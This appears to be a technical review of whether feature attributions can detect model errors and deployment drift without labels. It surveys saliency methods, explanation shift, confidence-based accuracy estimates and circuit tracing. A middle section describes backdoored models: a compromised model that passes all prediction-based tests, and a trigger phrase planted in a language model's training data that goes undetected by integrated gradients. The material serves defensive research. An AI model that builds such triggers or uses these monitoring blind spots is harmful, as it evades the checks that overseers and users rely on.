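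For the patient above, the three ratios are 3, −2 and 0.5, so the method picks the blood marker 55% of the time, the vaccine doses 36% and the fever 9%. Resetting the blood marker to zero lowers the score from 5 to −1 and reverses the prediction, but resetting either of the other features doesn't reverse it. If each copy changes one feature, about 45% of copies keep the original answer, so the attribution-based confidence is 0.45, while the model's own probability is 0.993.

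Whether this is a useful warning depends on the disease. If the blood marker is a definitive test, a good diagnosis should depend on it, and the low score is a false alarm. The method assumes that a correct prediction stays the same when some of the best evidence for it is removed. This is reasonable for photographs, since a boat with a few pixels missing still looks like a boat. In one example, Jha and colleagues pasted a patch onto a picture of a yawl (a small sailing boat) that made the classifier label it "banana". After they masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the label often changed back to "yawl". The same masking did not change the label of the original picture.

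The score needs no training data or labelled examples. When Jha and colleagues tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of pictures of letters. The score also fell, along with accuracy, as they rotated the digits, and it was low for most images they had altered to cause mistakes.

These tests mostly measure whether the score detects strange inputs. An operator who flagged everything at 0.85 or below would catch 81% of the clothing pictures but also flag 30% of ordinary digits. If the digit classifier were wrong about 1.7% of the time, like Hendrycks and Gimpel's, at most 6% of the flags on ordinary digits could point to real errors. Jha and colleagues compared their score with a trained confidence model on digits rotated by 50 degrees, but they reported only the distributions of the two sets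 of scores, not how well each ranked right answers above wrong ones.

### Comparing attributions with normal ones

ThirdEye instead looks for attributions that differ from those seen in normal operation. Stocco and colleagues tested it on networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. For each image, ThirdEye computes a heat map (also called a saliency map) with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several copies of the image with random noise added. It then reduces the map to one number in one of three ways.

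One score is the average intensity of the map. Stocco and colleagues justify it with the idea that attributions become weaker and more scattered before a failure, but an average only captures the weakening. It stays the same if the same total is spread over ten times as many pixels. Another score is the average pixel-by-pixel change from one map to the next. In the formula as printed, increases and decreases cancel, so this score equals the change in average intensity. It would be zero if the attributions moved from the road to the trees without changing in total.

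The remaining score does depend on where the attributions fall. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map and then tries to rebuild it. Stocco and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on maps from normal driving, so a large rebuilding error suggests a new map is unusual. Like Naagarajan and Streif, they set the alarm threshold using only normal operation, in this case by fitting a probability distribution to the scores.

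Across more than 70 simulations with more than 350 failures, ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds ahead. Some failures came from bad weather or lighting, and others from faults that Stocco and colleagues had deliberately introduced into the networks. ThirdEye caught 30% more failures than SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images. The average gain was 85% for failures caused by faulty networks, which makes sense because a damaged network can drive off the road while the camera images look normal. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) had found a similar advantage with a method that does need labels. A second network, trained to predict the steering network's error, did better with saliency maps than with images.

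Neither comparison includes a confidence score. A steering network doesn't provide one, because it outputs an angle with no probability attached. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco computed two such scores in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the steering angle varies. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much their steering angles differ. Grewal and colleagues again set the thresholds from normal driving.

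On the same simulator, with more than 250 failures, these methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. The best of them reached 94% on the F3 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to failures caught. Deep ensembles caught most failures with no false alarms. Grewal and colleagues also report that both methods were more efficient than ThirdEye, although an ensemble requires training several networks. Stocco and Tonella worked on both this comparison and ThirdEye, so they had no obvious reason to favour ThirdEye's rivals. For this task, disagreement between models seems to be a better warning than attributions, but the comparison does not show whether adding attributions would help.

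### Training a classifier on attributions

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, measured that added value directly, but their method needed labels. They used a RoBERTa language model trained to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Its training data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and they tested it on three other question sets.

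Ye and Durrett computed attributions with LIME and SHAP, two methods that need only the model's outputs. Both hide random sets of words, record how the output changes, and fit a linear model to the results. Each word's weight in the linear model is its attribution. SHAP weights the masked inputs so that the attributions approximate Shapley values. Ye and Durrett then added up the attributions of all words of the same grammatical type in the same part of the input, such as proper nouns in the question. If a question is about a particular person and that person's name has almost no attribution, the answer is more likely to be wrong. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 500 labelled answers to learn which attribution patterns accompany errors.

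The important comparison is with a classifier that receives every input except the attributions, namely the model's top probabilities, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and counts of word types. The table shows the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer, where higher is better) as the model answers increasing shares of the questions, starting with those the detector rates most likely to be answered correctly.

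| Detector | SQuAD with planted sentences | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability alone | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Probabilities and lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| The same, plus SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |

Attributions helped on all three sets. The gain was largest on questions where someone had added a sentence with a tempting wrong answer to the passage. On the quarter of those questions that each detector rated most likely to be answered correctly, the F1 score was 72.4 with the highest probability alone, 82.9 with word types and 92.3 with LIME attributions. Attributions should reveal this kind of error, because the model relies on the added sentence. On the two ordinary question sets, the gain was between one and two points.

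Surface features accounted for much more of the improvement when Ye and Durrett moved a different model to a new task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Adding word types to a classifier that used the model's probabilities raised its AUROC from 59.5 to 82.0, on a scale of 100. Adding LIME attributions as well raised it only to 82.6, and SHAP attributions didn't raise it at all. Without the word-type result, the explanations would have seemed extremely useful.

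The classifiers also had trouble with new kinds of questions. One trained on the planted sentences scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, worse than using the highest probability alone. Classifiers transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA scored 1.2 to 1.3 points above that baseline. Ye and Durrett also tried mixing familiar SQuAD questions into both the training and test data. The attribution-based classifier then did best for every pairing of known and unknown question sets, though part of this task is telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

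An operator who has labels and access to the model's weights may do better to train the model itself on those labels than to train a classifier on its attributions. After Ye and Durrett trained the question-answering model on the same 500 examples, its probabilities scored 92.7 on the planted sentences and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the attribution-based classifiers, and 77.6 on TriviaQA, slightly below them. The attribution-based method is therefore most useful for a model that an operator can query but not change, and even then LIME and SHAP need many queries per answer. *CATfOOD* (2023) extended the method to models with accessible internals, using attributions from gradients and attention weights, and added features from the model's internal representations of the words with high attributions.

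### Whether an unstable explanation is a warning

If fixing a typo changes which word the model relies on most, the prediction might seem less trustworthy. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such changes occur in two small encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, which output a label directly, and four larger decoder models from the Qwen and Llama families, which generate text. The models classified short texts and film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic.

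They measured each word's importance by deleting it and recording how much the probability of the predicted label fell. Then they edited the text, for example by swapping letters, deleting or shuffling words, replacing words with synonyms, or translating it into German and back, and checked whether the most important word was still the same. With 200 texts for each combination of model and dataset and 18 types and strengths of edit, this gave 64,800 comparisons.

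For the two encoders, the top word changed in about 47% of cases. The rate was about the same among cases where the predicted label stayed the same, so changes in the prediction don't explain it. For the decoders, the top word changed in between 7.5% and 13% of cases where the label stayed the same, and the largest model was the most stable. The decoders were also much larger than the encoders, so Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

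These results don't measure correctness, because Zhang and colleagues compared the label before an edit with the label after it, and never compared either with the right answer. They also say that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. The results do show how often a simple alarm would be wrong. If an encoder is right on 95% of texts and the alarm goes off whenever the top word changes, 1,000 texts would produce about 470 alarms and only 50 errors. Even if the alarm caught every error, 89% of alarms would be false.

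The alarm rate also depends heavily on the edit. Deleting words changed the encoders' top word 83% of the time, while substituting synonyms and back-translation changed it about 3% of the time. An operator could choose gentle edits, or average over many edits and flag only the most unstable texts. Instability might still rank errors above right answers then, and anyone could test this because all three datasets have labels.

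However, if a model gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and deleting any one word leaves it above 0.998, differences of less than 0.001 decide which word ranks first, and a typo can easily change the ranking. Such confident answers are usually right, so instability could be high on some of the safest predictions. Tie-breaking can also make attributions look stable. Zhang and colleagues broke ties by taking the leftmost word, so a model whose probability never moved would have the same top word every time. They mention very confident predictions as a possible cause of their results, but they checked this only by keeping cases where the label stayed the same, which doesn't rule it out. Comparing texts with equal confidence would be a better test.

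Some instability comes from the explanation method rather than the model. LIME and SHAP choose at random which features to hide, so two runs on the same input can rank the features differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) ran each method 50 times on the same inputs from four tabular datasets, including medical records, and measured how many of the top features kept a clearly separated order across runs. SHAP gave practically identical attributions across runs on two of the four datasets and was generally more stable than LIME. An alarm that uses LIME would therefore need repeated runs on the unedited input to show how much change to expect from chance. A doctor checking one patient's prediction can't reduce this noise by averaging over thousands of inputs, as someone monitoring a whole deployment can.

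### Whether attributions show what the model used

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created known faults to test whether attributions would reveal them. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of its training images deliberately mislabeled. For mislabeled images, they compared this network's attributions with those from a network trained on the same images with correct labels. The pairs of attributions scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested, on a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical.

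This result is weaker evidence against error detection than it may seem, because it concerns mislabelled training data and not wrong predictions. It also comes from comparing two models on the same input, whereas an error detector compares different inputs to one model. Maps that look similar can also differ in ways that a program would detect. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues gave clothing pictures to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the correlation between the two networks' pixel rankings was almost exactly zero.

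Some attribution methods can't warn of an error that arises in a network's upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in those layers with random values, and several methods that modify how gradients flow backwards through the network, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps. Ordinary gradients and integrated gradients are not among these methods.

In one test, attributions revealed a network's reliance on the background when every bird in the training set appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute this test in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on those images could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so nobody can be sure that the attributions should have highlighted the background.

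Their test avoids this problem. They gave bird photographs random labels, then altered those that had one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. Only the alteration could then predict the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy had to be using it. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and almost all of their attributions should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. The best, SHAP, placed an average of 69% of its attributions there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random attributions.

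Even an accurate attribution may not indicate whether the answer is right. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied the common intuition that a medical model should be distrusted if its attributions fall outside the area a doctor would examine. They trained networks to ignore everything outside regions that experts had marked, then tested them on data where a misleading clue had changed. In a toy task, the networks had to count crosses while a box in the corner gave away the answer during training, and those with better-placed attributions generalized better. On X-rays, where the misleading clue was the hospital or the angle of the image, the training methods improved accuracy, but accuracy was not strongly related to how well the attributions matched the experts' regions.

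The box never appeared in the training images of one toy network, because Viviano and colleagues had scrambled the pixels outside the crosses. That network generalized well but still had attributions on the box, so a rule that raises an alarm based on the location of attributions would have flagged it wrongly. These results compare whole networks, so they don't settle how well the rule would rank one network's individual predictions.

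### What people do with saliency maps

A person might notice a problem in an attribution that a simple formula misses. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Across three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels.

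The participants said they had mostly judged by the predictions, because they could see that the breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. People who can't judge the answer themselves might pay more attention to the maps. Adebayo and colleagues say they do not know whether their finding would hold for tasks in which participants have no expertise, which is where a label-free warning is most needed.

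Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they also often had no effect or made it worse. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference. Some studies found that the maps increased people's trust without improving their decisions, or made people more willing to accept wrong predictions.

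When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or finding its biases, saliency maps usually helped only on cases where the AI was wrong. When they had to classify the image with the AI's help, the maps usually helped only where the AI was right. A doctor diagnosing from a scan is classifying an image, so a saliency map shown alongside the AI's answer is least likely to help on the scans that the AI gets wrong. Asking a separate reviewer to look only for signs of an AI mistake would fit this evidence better.

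## Changes in explanations across a whole deployment

A hospital that has used a diagnostic model for a year may have thousands of predictions but no confirmed diagnosis for most of them. To judge whether the model is still reliable overall, the hospital can compare this month's attributions with those from when doctors last checked the model's accuracy.

An attribution depends on both the model and the input, so attributions can change because the patients have changed or because the model has, for instance after a vendor's update. A monitor designed to detect one kind of change can miss the other.

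### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the attributions of old and new predictions in four steps:

1. Compute Shapley values for old cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute them for the new cases.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell, from the Shapley values alone, whether a case is old or new.
4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on cases it has not seen.

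An AUROC near 0.5 means the model uses its inputs much as before. A higher value indicates an explanation shift, and the classifier's coefficients show which features contributed most to it. No step requires knowing whether a prediction was right. This AUROC measures how different the old and new cases are, so a high value doesn't mean the method is good at finding errors.

Attributions can reveal changes that don't show up in a model's predictions. The infection model from the previous section is $F(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1$, where $x_1$ is a blood marker, $x_2$ the number of vaccine doses and $x_3$ the days of fever. Suppose the average blood marker rises from 1 to 2 and the average number of doses from 1 to 2.5. The average score stays at 1, but the average Shapley values for these two features, measured against the old average patient, go from zero to 3 and −3. Changes in features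 the model doesn't use have no effect on the attributions. For example, this model doesn't use room numbers, so their Shapley values stay at zero if the hospital renumbers its rooms.

The hospital can't tell from either property whether accuracy has fallen. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two features plus noise, and the model has learned that sum. When the two features swap ranges, the attributions change a lot but the model stays just as accurate. Conversely, if a new strain of a disease changes what the blood marker means but the patients' records look the same, a fixed model produces the same attributions but makes more errors. This is called concept shift, and it is the two-worlds problem across a whole deployment. Mougan Navarro says the method can't detect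 concept shift or predict a loss of performance.

The thesis scores detectors by how well they track the amount of change in the data. By this measure, explanation shift did about as well as simpler checks in two tests. In a simulation where two features became increasingly correlated, explanation shift had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.97 for a simple distance between the old and new predictions. In the other test, a social group missing from the training data made up a growing share of the new cases. Explanation shift had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, compared with 0.99 for a feature-by-feature test of the inputs, which ignores the model.

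Explanation shift is probably more useful for finding out what changed. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether people had long commutes, then applied it to 2018 data from other places. The explanations differed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference. An engineer could investigate that feature, whereas a drop in average confidence would not identify one.

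### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An operator might prefer an estimate of the error rate to a measure of change. Garg and colleagues get one from confidence scores with a method called average thresholded confidence. It starts with old cases that have labels. Let $s$ be the model's confidence in a case (its highest probability, or the negative of its entropy). The operator picks a threshold $t$ so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate, then counts how many new cases fall below the same threshold:

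$$\Pr_{\text{old}}(s < t) = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{new}} = \Pr_{\text{new}}(s < t).$$

Suppose the model made wrong predictions for 100 of 1,000 earlier patients, and only its 100 least confident predictions had a confidence below 0.62. If 230 of this month's 1,000 predictions fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 23%.

The estimate can be exact even if some of the 230 predictions are right, as long as an equal number of wrong predictions lie above the threshold. The threshold $t$ is chosen so that these numbers match on the old data, and the method relies on them still matching on the new data. Confident errors can break this match. If a faulty scanner causes 50 additional errors, all with high confidence, the estimate doesn't change.

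Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracy on many shifted datasets. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence as the accuracy estimate, and disagreement is how often two separately trained copies of the model give different answers. The last column uses negative entropy. All methods use confidence scores calibrated on the old data.

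| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again or drawn in other styles | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
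| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The method had the smallest gap in every row, but its estimates were poor when the new data contained subtypes missing from the model's training data. An operator who can't check the answers may not know which row matches the deployment.

The method is not strictly label-free because it needs labelled old cases. Later methods have similar requirements. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation commonly assumes an unchanged relation between inputs and correct labels, an assumption that fails for the new strain of disease. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class, which helps when some diseases are rare and makes it possible to estimate measures other than accuracy.

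### Whether explanations change before accuracy falls

Attributions could still be worth monitoring alongside confidence if they gave an earlier warning. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* gives a reason they might. If a model can recognise a class from either of two patterns in a graph and one pattern slowly disappears, the model relies increasingly on the other. Its attributions change immediately, while its predictions stay correct for a while.

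The paper measures this lead against a loss of conformal coverage. A conformal predictor outputs a set of possible answers. Its operator uses labelled data to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. Conformal coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer, and it differs from coverage in selective classification.

One alarm tracked how much attribution the originally important parts of the graph had lost. In simulations with 30 runs per type of change, it came a median of 13 steps before coverage failed when nodes gradually disappeared, and 9 steps before when connections thinned out. When new nodes gradually took over connections, it came 14 steps too late. Also measuring how attribution was spread over the graph fixed this case, but that measure was added after the failure was seen. The alarm's lead also depended on the model having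 a second pattern to rely on. With thinning connections, the median lead was 20.5 steps for the 18 models that still classified well without the first pattern. For the other 12, the alarm typically came too late.

The model's uncertainty gave no advance warning at any threshold, so attributions did better than confidence in this study. But monitors that used only the graph's structure did about as well as attributions. When every threshold was set to avoid false alarms on a harmless change, the better structural monitor gave a median warning of 8 steps, and the main attribution alarm gave 3. The structural monitors also caught the harmful shift from the first section that the main attribution alarm missed. The attribution alarm did better on networks of real transactions, where it detected artificial drift 27 steps ahead and was the only one of these monitors without false alarms on stable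 data. No label-free signal in the study warned of a real, abrupt market shutdown.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that on tabular data, Shapley values could stay stable while a model's reliability collapsed. In some cases the false positive rate rose sharply for protected groups but the attributions did not change. This may be partly because Zafar and colleagues compared only the ranking of the most important features. Mougan Navarro found that a ranking-based comparison had a correlation of only 0.52 with the size of a simulated shift, compared with 0.99 for the full distribution of attributions. Zafar and colleagues recommend running attributions alongside a confidence-based performance estimate and a test for changed inputs, and auditing the model if any of the three raises an alarm.

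### Two models that pass the same tests

Accuracy tests can also miss a problem that was in the model from the start. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that a sound model and a compromised one can get identical results on every test that uses only the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Such tests include accuracy, calibration error and conformal coverage. The paper calls this result a separation theorem, and the proof constructs such a pair of models.

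To see how it works, add an input $x_4$ to the infection model, equal to 1 if the blood sample went through a certain new analyser and 0 otherwise. The hospital had not yet bought the analyser when it tested the model, so $x_4$ is 0 for every test patient. The sound model ignores $x_4$ and the compromised one gives it a large weight:

$$F_{\text{sound}}(x) = F(x), \qquad F_{\text{comp}}(x) = F(x) + 10x_4.$$

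With $x_4 = 0$, the added term is zero, so each test patient gets the same score from both models. Any measure calculated from the predictions and the correct labels is then also the same for both. Testing more patients doesn't help as long as $x_4$ stays at 0. A statistical test that uses only these results will flag the compromised model exactly as often as the sound one.

Then the analyser arrives and $x_4$ becomes 1. For a healthy patient whose score was −4, the compromised model now gives a score of 6 and diagnoses an infection, while the sound model still gives −4. The compromised model was 98.2% confident in the right answer and is now 99.8% confident in the wrong one, so average thresholded confidence would not reveal this error. Explanation shift would reveal it, because $x_4$ now has a large Shapley value, and so would a simple check for inputs that used to be constant.

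Shakhovska and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated problem of 12 features, to which they added a column of zeros. The compromised model gave that column a weight of 8. On the test data, both models had an accuracy of 0.82, a conformal coverage of 0.88 and a calibration error of 0.02. Once the column took nonzero values, the sound model's accuracy stayed at 0.82, while the compromised model's fell to 0.41. When the column varied slightly during testing, the models' coverage still differed by less than 0.005, although their internal sensitivities differed clearly.

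The theorem describes a real danger, since an attacker can train a model to respond to a trigger that never occurs in ordinary test data. Someone who has only that data must examine the model's mechanism to find the trigger. A tester who can choose new inputs could instead expose the compromised model by setting $x_4$ to 1 for a few test patients, without access to the model's weights. The theorem excludes this test because these inputs lie outside the test distribution. Trying each input works for a model with four inputs, but a language model has too many possible trigger phrases to test them all.

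### Which attributions reveal the hidden weight

Access to the mechanism is also not enough if the tester uses the wrong attribution method. These are the attributions of $x_4$ for any test patient:

| Method | Sound model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline of the average test patient | 0 | 0 |

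The gradient is the weight. Gradient times input multiplies that weight by $x_4$, which is 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values multiply the weight by the difference between $x_4$ and its baseline, and that difference is also 0. An auditor who computed Shapley values for a million test patients would get the same values for both models.

Shakhovska and colleagues use gradients in the proof. They average the size of each input's gradient and compare the resulting list, or profile, with a reference profile $\varphi^0$ by cosine distance:

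$$S = 1 - \cos(\varphi, \varphi^0).$$

The infection models have profiles (3, 2, 0.5, 0) and (3, 2, 0.5, 10), which give $S = 0.66$. In the demonstration, $S$ was about 0.81.

Gradients work here because the model is linear. If a neural network instead added $20\max(0, x_4 - 0.5)$, its predictions would match the compromised model's when $x_4$ is 0 or 1, but its gradient for $x_4$ would be zero for every test patient. The formal proof avoids this problem by averaging gradients over reference inputs in which every feature varies. But a tester who has such inputs could also run both models on them and see that their predictions differ.

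An experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues shows this limitation in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict which messages people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages from one class. When 20% of that class contained the phrase, adding it to other messages changed the model's answer to the attacker's choice 99% of the time. Conformal coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. Integrated gradients on clean messages also did not reveal the trigger, because words that are absent from a message can't receive attribution. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their method.

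Even if a gradient reveals the hidden weight, it doesn't show that the weight is wrong. If the hospital used the new analyser only for patients with confirmed infections, the compromised model would be more accurate. The comparison needs a reference profile from a model that someone already trusts, or a doctor who knows that the analyser should make no difference. If the compromised model were the reference, the alarm would flag the sound model instead.

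### What the experiments on real messages measured

Shakhovska and colleagues tested their monitor on 30,066 Telegram messages from eleven channels reporting on war, posted between January and June 2026. A linear model predicted from the text whether a message would be among the most or least forwarded. They trained it on messages from January and applied it to later months. These are the results for 2,400 training messages, where coverage should be about 0.90 and an $S$ above 0.20 counts as a failure:

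| Month | Accuracy | Conformal coverage | Explanation drift $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| February | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| March | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| April | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| May | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, but $S$ did not change. Shakhovska and colleagues calculated $S$ from the weights of a fixed model, so the new messages could not affect it. Mougan and colleagues compute attributions on the new inputs, so the output of their method could have changed.

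$S$ did change with the amount of training data, falling from 0.33 with 300 messages to 0.13 with 4,000. It also rose to 0.26 when Shakhovska and colleagues compressed the model by setting the smallest 70% of its weights to zero. Coverage was still acceptable at that point, at 0.88, and failed only after heavier compression. $S$ is therefore a plausible check on a retrained or compressed model, but it does not help detect changes in the world outside the model.

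$S$ has a mixed record at detecting sabotage. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the training messages of the widely forwarded class. As they increased the share of messages with the cue to 80%, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on validation data that also contained the cue improved from 0.73 to 0.89, and coverage stayed near 0.90. Of these measures, only $S$ pointed towards the problem, rising steadily from 0.10 to 0.18. But it stayed below the alarm limit of 0.20, and the clean model in the table above also had a value of 0.18.

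The paper's most striking practical result is a label-free monitor whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error of a model trained on Reddit posts about climate. The main text describes these scores as combining changes in the inputs, explanation stability and the model's uncertainty. According to the supplement, however, the scores behind this correlation are the average of one minus the model's highest probability, which is a confidence score that doesn't use explanations.

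The Reddit correlation also comes from only five yearly values, each compared with the error in the same year, so the monitor tracked errors rather than forecasting them. On Telegram, the correlation was 0.60 across five monthly values. The true error rose in every period in both datasets, so a monitor that only counted the years or months would have had a correlation of 1. On Reddit, the monitor's score rose only from 0.24 to 0.27 while the error rate rose from 15% to 35%.

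The paper also reports that abstaining reduced errors by 28%. This figure comes from the Reddit data, where answering only half of the posts lowers the error rate from 32% to 23%. Answering 70% lowers it to 27%. $S$ has one value for the whole model, so other signals must rank the posts to determine which ones to skip.

Shakhovska and colleagues did test how much explanations add to prediction-based signals. They measured how much of the variation in true error each kind of signal accounted for across different conditions:

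| Signals | Telegram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | 14% | 25% |
| Predictions alone | 75% | 57% |
| Both | 76% | 67% |

Explanations added almost nothing on Telegram and 10 percentage points on Reddit. Even the Reddit gain may not require explanations, because in the main experiments on both datasets, $S$ had the same value in every period and varied only with the number of training examples, which an operator can usually look up.

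## Tracing the computation behind a reasoning step

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answered 105 instead of 147 when computing 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the other 7. The mistake was in an intermediate operation, and attributions to the input might not reveal it, because a correct solution depends on the same four numbers. Circuit tracing is an attempt to map such intermediate computations, and Zhao and colleagues built an error detector from the maps.

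### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word separately. An MLP consists of thousands of artificial neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activity is hard to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP that does roughly the same calculation with units that are easier to interpret, called features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the basic version:

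$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ determine what activates a feature, and the decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what an active feature adds to the output. Training minimises

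$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - W_{\text{dec}}\,z - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the approximation error. The second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. Raising $\lambda$ makes the transcoder sparser but less accurate. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and then name it, so a label such as "multiplication feature" is a person's summary of a pattern.

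Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. When they substituted their largest one into an 18-layer model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore added terms to correct the transcoder's errors, and they held the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version produces exactly the original output, though possibly by a different mechanism.

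An attribution graph describes this corrected version. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the input to $t$ changes per unit of $s$. This is gradient times input, applied to an internal feature. Suppose a feature for "5 + 9" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the answer "14", while a multiplication feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2 on it. The edges are 2 and −0.6, so the "14" feature receives 1.4 in total. A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune the nodes to a tenth of their number, at the price of explaining about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

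Some causes of error don't appear in the graph. It shows what information attention moved between words but not why, so if a model reads the wrong line of a patient's file, the graph shows the effects of that mistake but not its cause. Inactive features have no edges, so the graph can't directly show that a necessary feature was missing.

A graph can still help explain a single mistake. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The model's preference for its chosen token came overwhelmingly from internal biases, especially the start-of-text marker, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. Finding such patterns by eye takes too long for routine monitoring, so Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to find them.

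### The four stages of Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. They first used 10 billion tokens of text to train a transcoder for each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active at each token.

In the second stage, they use the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* to build an attribution graph for every step of a written solution. They trace each graph back from the model's predictions at the step's last token.

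The third stage turns the graph into a fixed list of numbers. After pruning the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, they compute three groups of statistics:

- **Global statistics:** the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token, and the entropy of the next-token distribution.
- **Node statistics:** the average, maximum and spread of the features' activations, their influence on the output, and how many are active in each layer.
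- **Topological statistics:** how densely the nodes are connected, whether a few hubs dominate, and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output.

Finally, they train a classifier on steps labelled right or wrong. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

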